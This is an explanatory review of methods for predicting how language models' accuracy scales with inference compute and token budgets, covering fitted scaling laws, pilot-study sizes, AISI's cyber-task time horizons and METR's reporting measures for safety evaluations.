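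Another way to rank tasks without running a model is by how fast the number of steps in a standard algorithm grows with the size of the problem. This ranking correlated only weakly with the models' token use (0.008 to 0.213). Sorting has a fast algorithm but took 5,466 tokens on average, because the answer is a whole list. Finding a subset of numbers with a given sum can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, yet the models used only 3,508 tokens, presumably because they often found a solution without an exhaustive search. With 12 tasks, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the data don't exclude a moderate relationship. The length of the correct answer was a better guide to the area-based score, with an average correlation of 0.60.

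Even a reliable ranking gives little information about how much accuracy improves with compute. A task scores 0.5 if accuracy is 50% at every budget, but also if accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% halfway along the logarithmic compute axis.

The order of difficulty can also change between weak and strong models. In *CaveBench*, a model sees images from inside a simulated apparatus and has to work out what someone did to the apparatus from outside. GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest in electromagnetism, at 57.5%, compared with 62.5–80.0% in the other four areas of physics. Qwen3.8 27B scored highest in electromagnetism, at 25.0%, compared with 0–17.5% in the others.

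### The shape of the curve

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one formula describes models of different sizes. The five models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and were all trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They added lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, judged whether a string of digits contained an even number of ones (parity), and picked out the number at a given position in a list (index). Each task had 100 problems at each of 12 sizes, from 2 to 500 items. Responses could run to 75,000 tokens, so the curves show accuracy against problem size rather than token budget.

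For a model with $N$ parameters, Laber and colleagues assume that the probability of solving a problem with $n$ items is

$$p_N(n)=p_\infty+(p_0-p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu_N}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate for very small problems, $p_\infty$ is the rate for very large ones, and $\nu_N$ controls how quickly accuracy falls between them. We would expect an exponential if a model handles each item correctly with the same probability $q$ and any error makes the answer wrong. The probability of success is then $q^n$, and $\nu = -1/\ln q$. On addition, $\nu$ rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. If $p_0$ is 1 and $p_\infty$ is 0, these values correspond to handling each number correctly 96.3% and 99.7% of the time.

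Their statistical model is hierarchical, which means that every language model has its own $\nu_N$ but all five values lie near a common trend:

$$\log \nu_N=\log c+\beta\log\frac{N}{\tilde N}+\eta\,\xi_N.$$

$\tilde N$ is the geometric mean of the model sizes, $c$ is the trend's value at that size, and $\beta$ is the slope. $\xi_N$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, so $\eta$ measures how far individual models deviate from the trend. Laber and colleagues fitted one version with the same $p_\infty$ for every model and another in which it varied between models. The table gives the estimates at the recommended sampling temperature from whichever version predicted left-out results better.

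| Task | $\beta$, with 95% interval | Change in $\nu$ when model size doubles | Typical deviation from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) | × 1.61 | × 1.22 |
| Index | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) | × 1.43 | × 1.60 |
| Parity | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) | × 1.19 | × 1.55 |
| Brackets | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) | × 1.05 | × 1.34 |

The exponential form therefore transfers better between models than the benefit of size does between tasks. Doubling a model's size helped considerably on addition and perhaps not at all on brackets. The lower limit $p_\infty$ did not always transfer between models. On long bracket problems, the larger models' accuracy fell to about 50%, as if they were guessing, while the smaller models' accuracy fell towards zero because they often gave no answer.

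The last column of the table indicates how wrong a forecast for another model in the family might be. If the trend predicts 37% accuracy at some problem size, a typical deviation would put the true figure at about 29% or 44% on addition, and at about 20% or 54% on the index task. Laber and colleagues didn't test such a forecast directly. They left out one combination of model and problem size at a time, so the fit always included that model's results at other sizes.

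They also found that the average length of correct responses grew as a power of problem size. On the index task the exponent was between 0.52 and 0.57 for all five models, so doubling the list made correct responses 43% to 48% longer on average. This helps in choosing token caps. If correct responses to 50-item problems average 1,000 tokens, an exponent of 0.55 gives an average of about 3,100 tokens for 400 items. The cap would need to be well above this average because many correct responses would be longer.

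Larger models did not consistently produce shorter outputs, but individual models' output lengths typically differed from the trend by a factor of about 1.5. A researcher could therefore use the growth rate from another model in the family but would still need to measure the new model's output length at one problem size. It isn't clear how far this applies outside the family. Even within the family, the largest model is built on Llama and the others on Qwen, so differences between it and the others could come from either size or base model.

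### Predicting the level from training

A joint law for training and inference compute estimates the level of a new model's curve from the model's size and training data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* adds a term for repeated attempts to a standard training law:

$$L(N,D,k)=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+\frac{G}{k^\gamma}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $k$ is the number of attempts at each question. $L$ is the average of $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ over the questions, so it is zero if the model always succeeds. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters, training data and attempts. The other letters are constants to estimate.

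The formula makes the strong assumption that $G$ and $\gamma$ are the same for every model. A given number of attempts then lowers $L$ by the same amount for each model, which roughly multiplies their success rates by the same factor. If 16 attempts raise a weak model from 5% to 15%, they should raise a stronger one from 20% to 60%. A model that already succeeds half the time can't improve by the same factor, because its success rate would exceed 100%. A second version avoids this problem by giving each model a beta distribution of success rates, much as Kazdan and colleagues do. The mean and spread of the distribution depend on the training loss predicted from $N$ and $D$, so the benefit of sampling can differ between models.

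The researchers used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and eight simple tasks. For the held-out test, they fitted both versions to 85 models and predicted the results of the other 21, which they had trained on far more data for their size. The relative error was 2.8% for the first version and 8.4% for the second, and both overestimated performance. These figures apparently refer to different quantities, loss and accuracy, so they don't show which version is better. The test was also fairly easy because the new models used the same training method and source of text as the old ones, and the researchers held out no tasks. All the models are tiny by current standards, and inference-time compute here means repeated attempts, so the results don't show how a large reasoning model gains from a longer trace.

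The law is mainly useful for dividing compute between training and use. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, while $k$ attempts take about $2Nk$ for each token position. With 2 billion operations per position, a model with 37 million parameters can therefore make 27 attempts, while one with 901 million can make only one. With equal training compute, the smaller model solved 57.9% of a set of simple reasoning problems and the larger one 18.4%. These are pass@k figures, so the smaller model's advantage depends on being able to recognise a correct answer.

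### An exchange rate between training and inference

Another way to transfer a curve's level from one model to another is to estimate how much extra inference compute makes up for less training. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute (about 25 times as much) to compensate. Ruiloba Portilla compares this with an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of one to two orders of magnitude.

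The figure of 1.4 comes from a single comparison on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, and those trained with about $10^{25}$ needed 111,300. That is a ratio of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which doesn't quite match the 1.4 reported. The ratio is also in tokens rather than operations, and larger models usually use more operations per token. If the better-trained models had about three times as many active parameters, the ratio in operations would be under 5, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Each point on the curves is an average over the ten best models in a range of token use, so the curves compare different models and don't show how one model's accuracy changes with compute.

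The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day and trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. A single exchange rate can't fit both results, though each slope comes from only three effort settings. The larger model generally had the steeper slope on harder benchmarks, perhaps because the smaller one already did well on the easy ones. The newer models McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath showed a similar advantage.

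### Errors outside the fitted range

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, give a clearer picture of what happens when a formula leaves the models used to fit it. Their law predicts performance from training compute $C$ and prompt length $n$, where longer prompts contain more worked examples. It therefore concerns text the model reads, not reasoning it writes. For prompts that fit within the model's limit, performance is approximately

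$$\left[1-e^{-A(C/C_0)^\alpha}\right]\left[1-e^{-B(n/n_0)^\beta}\right].$$

Each bracketed term rises towards 1 and levels off. Because the law multiplies these terms, extra examples raise the prediction only slightly if the model hasn't been trained enough to use them. Another term brings the prediction close to zero once the prompt exceeds the context limit.

Montgomery and colleagues fitted the law to 12 versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, whose training compute differed by only a factor of two. They then applied it to five other models. The table gives average errors in percentage points. Translation is scored by its similarity to a reference text.

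| Test | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 models used for fitting | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Prompts over 10,000 tokens, after a fit to shorter ones | 1.7 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2-70B, a larger model of the same family | 0.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Four models from other families | 5.4 | 10.5 | 4.7 |

The law worked about as well for the larger Llama model as for the models used to fit it, but much less well for other families. Its worst prediction, for Gemma-2-2B on common sense, was 26 points too low. It was only 5 points off for Gemma-2-9B, so accuracy on one model in a family does not guarantee accuracy on another. The errors on long prompts may be small partly because some cases are easy to predict, since a model nearly always fails when a prompt is well beyond its limit.

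### When the curve changes direction

A borrowed curve can also predict the wrong direction of change, which did not happen in the cases above. On CaveBench, where a model must get all six steps of a question right, higher effort raised Sol's accuracy by 14.5 points but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 7.5 points. Adding Sol's gain to Gemini's 15.5% at low effort would give a forecast of 30.0%, which is 22 points too high. A forecast of no change would have been 7.5 points too high.

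Neither change is likely to be due to chance, though Gemini's is only slightly larger than the margin of error, which is about six points for two separate sets of 200 answers. In the benchmark's main comparison, which used medium effort, Sol scored 68.0%, between its low- and high-effort scores, while Gemini scored 21.5%, above both of its own. If those runs are comparable to the low- and high-effort runs, Sol's accuracy rose steadily with effort, while Gemini's rose and then fell.

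*CaveBench* suggests that Gemini made worse use of the extra reasoning, but the fall could also partly reflect unfinished reasoning, since high-effort responses are more likely to reach the token limit. Gemini could write up to 6,144 tokens and Sol up to 8,192. If a response contained no usable answer, the model got one more request, at low effort, to finish within 2,048 tokens.

The effect of effort also varied within the benchmark. Sol's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on questions about light passing through a transparent part under load. Each figure comes from only ten questions, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

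### How many pilot runs are enough

The size of the pilot depends on how much of the fitted curve the researcher reuses. If the shape is known and only the level must be estimated, measuring accuracy at one compute budget is enough. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 questions, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, try to get more out of 50 questions by using what other models' answers reveal about them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $z$ and a discrimination $d$, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a right answer is

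$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d(\theta-z)}}.$$

Results from existing models supply $z$ and $d$, so a new model has only one unknown, its ability $\theta$. The procedure estimates $\theta$ from the answers so far, chooses the question that would be most informative at that ability, and repeats. The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ then gives pass@k for every question, including those the new model never attempted. With $\theta = 1$ and $d = 1$, the model's success rate on a single attempt is 73% for a question of difficulty 0 and 12% for one of difficulty 3. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is nearly 100% for the first question and 72% for the second.

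Truong and colleagues report that 50 questions per benchmark gave estimates at least as useful as those from the traditional approach. This result comes from their study of training compute, with 6,612 saved model versions and 37,682 questions. For inference-time compute, they tested 12 models on 120 questions with up to 2,500 samples each. They call this evidence preliminary, and it covers repeated sampling but not longer reasoning. The method also assumes that a question that is relatively hard for one model is relatively hard for all. The electromagnetism results on CaveBench are a reason not to assume this for a new benchmark.

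Two studies of training compute suggest that combining data from many curves can improve predictions. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the histories of openly available models and used it to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a fitted logistic curve, and it also worked for model families and tasks outside its training data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) covers benchmarks where small models score almost zero. The researchers gave the models hints of varying strength and fitted one law to model scale and hint level together. When they forecast the largest model's accuracy without hints, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard law. Neither study tests whether a similar approach would predict the effect of more reasoning.

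If the researcher can't assume the slope, the pilot needs at least two budgets. A third budget between them would show whether accuracy rises and then falls. CaveBench's 200 questions per setting were just enough to detect Gemini's 7.5-point fall in accuracy. With 50 questions, the margin of error would have been about 13 points, too large to distinguish the fall from noise. For changes of this size, a reasonable pilot is about 200 questions at each of three budgets, or 600 responses for each new combination of model and task.

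## Predicting performance beyond the largest budget tested

A pilot can measure accuracy only at budgets someone will pay for, but many forecasts concern much larger budgets. Extrapolating that far is the hardest use of a compute curve because the forecaster has no result to check the prediction against. In an earlier example, formulas that fit the same measurements gave predictions 19 points apart at only eight times the largest measured budget.

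Safety evaluators need these forecasts most, since they want to know what a model could do for an attacker who spends much more than they do. According to slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), a safety evaluation usually has a budget below $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. Going from $100 to $10 million is a factor of 100,000, or nearly 17 doublings. If a model gains 2 points per doubling, plus or minus half a point, the predicted gain is 33 points, plus or minus about 8. This assumes that the curve stays log-linear over that range.

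If accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more compute. Even a flat curve doesn't set a firm upper limit. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the weak scaling in their tests is a property of their protocol, and that other scaffolds, tools or ways of dividing the compute might bring larger gains.

### What a higher cap revealed

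AISI showed in July 2026 that tests with a low token cap can miss tasks that models solve with larger budgets. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of its cyber tasks, and up to 50 million for some of them. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

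AISI also expresses results as time horizons. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need for it, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success. To estimate the horizon, researchers fit a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. A common choice is the logistic curve

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(h/h_{50})^{s}},$$

where $h$ is the length of the task, $h_{50}$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $s$ controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then $h_{50}\cdot 4^{-1/s}$. With $h_{50}$ = 8 hours and $s$ = 1, it is 2 hours.

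Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Progress also appears faster at the larger budget, where AISI's fitted trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, which was AISI's earlier estimate for the period since late 2024, a trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.9 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 17-fold instead of 6-fold.

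The 14-hour figure may itself be an extrapolation. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, which covers AISI's earlier estimates, says the longest task in the suite was 12 hours. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the fitted curve crosses 80% beyond the last data point. AISI had also warned that success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high for it to calculate horizons. The July analysis used a penalised fit, which gives a finite estimate even when a model solves nearly every task, but that estimate then depends partly on the penalty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the 2.5-million cap. This result is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of 2 hours at the same cap, unless the two analyses used different tasks or models.

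The comparison between budgets may also overstate the gain from extra compute. AISI calculated the horizons from "token-censored" success rates, which presumably count a run as successful at a given budget only if it had succeeded by then. METR warns that cutting a long run short is equivalent to running with a smaller budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that expects to have 50 million tokens may spend the first 2.5 million exploring. If AISI's agents did this, the 2-hour figure understates what they could do with a budget of 2.5 million.

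Studies disagree on whether newer models gain more from each extra token. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional compute than older ones do. Ruiloba Portilla found that the largest useful budget grows over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the next model's accuracy will rise more steeply with compute.

### Human time as a guide to tokens

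For tasks longer than any in the test, the most useful predictor so far is the time a person would need. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs increases with this time as a power law, in both its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. By AISI's rough figures, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week.

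AISI gives an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 but doesn't specify whether tokens grow as a power of human time or the reverse. If tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7, a task ten times as long needs 5 times as many tokens, or 10 times as many if the exponent is 1. If human time instead grows as tokens to the power 0.7, the longer task needs about 27 times as many. AISI's examples fit this last reading best, since a one-hour task is 60 times as long as a one-minute task but needs about a thousand times as many tokens. The time horizons also support this reading, because a 20-fold increase in tokens made the frontier horizon 7 times as long, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.65.

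Extending that relationship by another factor of ten, to 500 million tokens, would give a horizon of about 63 hours. Little evidence supports this forecast. AISI describes the variation around its trend as significant and human time as an imperfect measure of difficulty. It has tested the relationship only on cyber and software tasks. The data also exclude every task that no agent solved. If some long tasks need more tokens than any run was allowed, the data include only those that need fewer tokens, and the true relationship could be steeper. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work.

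The relationship is more useful for choosing a token cap than for predicting a score, because it gives an estimate of how many tokens a success would take but not of whether the model can succeed. If similar tasks usually take 5 million tokens, a failure after 2 million is weak evidence that the model can't do the task, and a failure after 50 million is much stronger evidence. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this principle, by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest task a model can solve levels off as the budget rises.

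AISI also suggests looking for the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success. In an invented example, an agent attempts a task ten times. With a cap of 1 million tokens, one run succeeds and the ten runs use about 10 million tokens in total. With a cap of 5 million, six runs succeed and the total is 38 million, or 6.3 million per success. With a cap of 20 million, a seventh run succeeds after 15 million tokens, but the three failures use 60 million between them, which raises the average to 13.3 million per success. The 5-million cap uses the fewest tokens per success, but it misses the seventh success, which could be the one a safety evaluator most needs to know about.

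### Longer tasks or more compute per task

An agent may use more tokens because it is attempting longer tasks or because it is using more on tasks of the same length. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes separating the two by expressing an agent's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. It predicts that an agent's cost will at first grow in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's does, but that past some length the agent will need disproportionately more compute. In domains where answers are easy to check, for example, eight times the compute might only double the time horizon. The shape of this curve is a hypothesis, illustrated with invented data.

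AISI's horizons can be roughly converted into costs by assuming that tokens cost $2 per million and an expert charges $100 an hour. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the agent costs up to $5 for a two-hour task that would cost $200 with an expert, or 2.5% as much. With 50 million tokens, it costs up to $100 for a 14-hour task that would cost $1,400, or 7% as much. The token budget grew 20-fold while task length grew sevenfold, so spending per hour of human work rose about threefold. At these prices the agent is still far cheaper than the expert, so an attacker would have little financial reason to stop at 50 million tokens.

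AISI suggests that benchmark curves can rise smoothly because each larger budget brings another group of longer tasks within reach. Such a curve must plateau once the benchmark runs out of longer tasks, even if the model could use a larger budget to solve tasks that take people weeks. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not.

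### Compute beyond the training range

A forecast may also fail because the budget exceeds the compute per task used in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, distinguishes gains up to that amount from gains beyond it, which it calls compute extrapolation. If a developer trains a model with reasoning traces of at most 100,000 tokens, accuracy may stop improving at about that length or may still be improving at a million tokens. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 stopped improving at this boundary, and that developers began to get past it only within the last year, perhaps only in some domains.

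Tillman places the boundary, $N$, at the 99th percentile of compute, so that tasks using $N$ operations or fewer account for at least 99% of all training compute. This is meant to stop a single very long training task from moving the boundary, but it can fail. If ordinary tasks use $10^{17}$ operations each and one task uses $10^{21}$, that task makes up more than 1% of the total and moves the boundary unless there are at least about a million ordinary ones.

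Two measures describe what happens past $N$. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains past $N$ with those that the earlier curve predicts. If $f$ is a curve fitted to performance below $N$, the slope at compute $C$ is the number $p$ for which

$$\text{performance at } C = f(N)+p\,[f(C)-f(N)].$$

Suppose performance is 60% at $N$ and the fitted curve predicts 70% at $4N$. If the model reaches 65%, it has made half the predicted gain, so the slope $p$ is 0.5. A slope of 1 means that the old curve still holds, and a slope of 0 means that extra compute has stopped helping.

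Outsiders can't calculate either measure for a commercial model, because developers don't publish how much compute each task used in training. Steady gains up to 1 million tokens would look the same whether $N$ was 1 million or 50 million. Evaluators can't infer $N$ from a plateau either, because the model may have solved every benchmark task it can.

With small open models, researchers can set the training cap themselves. Besides the runs with a 4,000-token cap, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, once on hard competition mathematics and once on GSM8K, whose school-level problems need much less reasoning. They tested each version on 60 AIME problems, with 16 answers per problem.

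| Token cap in the test | Original model | Trained on competition problems | Trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | 2.8% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | 20.7% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% |

Up to 8,000 tokens, the version trained on competition problems looks the most promising. If its accuracy rose by another 27.7 points, as it did over the last doubling, it would reach 78% at 16,000 tokens. Instead it leveled off at 56.5%, so Tillman's slope was 0.22 at 16,000 tokens and the ceiling was at most twice the training cap. The GSM8K version had the same cap, but its accuracy rose faster above the cap than below it, with a slope of 1.8 at 16,000 tokens.

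Knowing the training cap would therefore not have been enough to predict these curves. Zavidnyi and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the cap cut off responses in training, since a response that ran out of tokens received no reward. Cutoffs were less frequent on the easier problems, so training did less to teach the model to stop early. The GSM8K version may also have retained the original model's ability to use 64,000 tokens effectively. Large commercial models may behave differently from a model with 4 billion parameters.

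### Which measure to report

METR's comparison of ability measures starts from two curves, which plot an agent's score and a person's score against spending. Several common measures are incomplete when the agent's score is still rising at the largest budget tested.

| Measure | What it reports | If the curve is still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed cost | The score at one chosen budget | Valid for that budget, but a lower bound for larger ones |
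| Score at the plateau | The score once extra spending adds little | Not yet measurable |
| Cost of a fixed score | The least spending that reaches a target | Unknown for targets the agent has not reached |
| Returns to spending | The gain from each increase in budget | Measurable, but may change past the cap |
| Time horizon | The length of human task the agent can do at a set budget | Likely to rise with the budget |
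| Expenditure horizon | The largest equal budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person | Unknown if the agent is still ahead at the cap |

The expenditure horizon comes closest to answering a question about large budgets, but it is sensitive to small errors in slope. Suppose an agent scores 50 points for $10 and gains 5 each time spending doubles, while a person scores 20 points for $10 of work and gains 10. The person catches up after six doublings, at $640. If the agent gains 6 points per doubling, the person catches up at about $1,810. METR notes that the horizon is unstable when the two slopes are similar.

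Measures based on human time could let forecasters predict an agent's performance on a new task from how long the task takes a person, without a pilot, if the agent's time horizon were the same on every kind of task. METR states a uniform time horizon only as a condition, and the differences between benchmarks with similar subjects suggest that it often doesn't hold.

### Reporting curves and projecting them

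Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o1, argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, that single-score benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposed evaluating models by their curves of performance against compute. Under his proposal, benchmarks and developers' preparedness frameworks (their rules for handling dangerous capabilities) would also have to account for realistic use at high compute. The Stanford CS224R slides add that safety evaluations should project test-time compute. An evaluator would run the model at several affordable budgets, extend the curve to the budgets an attacker could afford, and state how uncertain the extension is.

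Reporting the measured part of the curve takes relatively few resources when one long run yields results at every smaller budget, but reaching budgets large enough to be informative takes more. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), some frontier evaluations already need hundreds of millions of tokens, and faster model releases leave less time to run them. METR adds that the cost should include any experiments the agent runs, which a token count leaves out.

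Validation is the more serious difficulty. Checking a projection to $10 million means spending $10 million on at least one task, and a single success or failure would be weak evidence about a predicted probability. An evaluator can instead fit the curve to runs of up to $100 and test it at $1,000. That would expose a poor formula, but it would not show that the formula still holds at $10 million, a budget 10,000 times larger.

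The gains of the agents that Liu and colleagues tested shrank at the largest budgets, so extending their steep early slope in a straight line would overshoot. A more cautious projection assumes that the attacker runs fresh sessions and keeps the best result, which adds a fixed 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in sessions. Suppose an agent once gained 500 points per tenfold increase in budget but now gains 300. Over the next hundredfold increase, extending the old slope gives 1,000 points, extending the current one gives 600, and running a hundred fresh sessions gives 800. The projection from fresh sessions works only if the attacker can tell which result is best. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, a similar projection runs into the earlier problem of estimating very small success rates.

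### Tests published since July

In July 2026, AISI listed predicting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and said it was developing methods. As of early December, it appears not to have published a tested one. In August it released optstop, a tool that reduces the number of repeated attempts in an evaluation. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how optstop keeps repeating the questions whose results are still uncertain and stops repeating the others. In a 200-question evaluation with ten planned attempts at each question, it removed 57% to 97% of the attempts across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when success rates are close to zero, where a rare success matters most. The compute saved could be used for longer runs, but optstop doesn't predict how those runs would perform.

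*TokenCast* (2026) forecasts how many tokens an agent will use on a task, which would help in budgeting for such runs. At the start of a task, its 90% intervals contained the actual token count 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for intervals the agents gave themselves. Forecasts for a model outside the training data were much weaker. In one test, their average error was slightly worse than that of always guessing the new model's median use (1.02 times as large), and slightly better after the method had seen 20 of that model's tasks (0.95 times). Forecasting a new model's token use may therefore be difficult, even without also predicting whether its runs will succeed.

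*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It asks language models to forecast the rest of a run from its beginning, using runs in which an agent's work is scored several times. The record is cut at 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the budget, and the forecaster predicts the best score reached by later points in the run, giving three quantiles for each point to express its uncertainty. Some forecasters see only the curve, while others also get the run's settings or a full description of the task. The comparison includes GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and an automatic curve fitter.

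The skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error of assuming no further progress. A score of zero means that the forecast was no better than repeating the last value. The score is undefined for runs that make no progress after the cut, because the baseline's error is then zero, so the researchers exclude these runs and report them separately. This matters in practice because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which runs will stall. The longest forecasts in this design cover a 20-fold increase in budget, while going from a $100 evaluation to a $10 million attack is a 100,000-fold increase.
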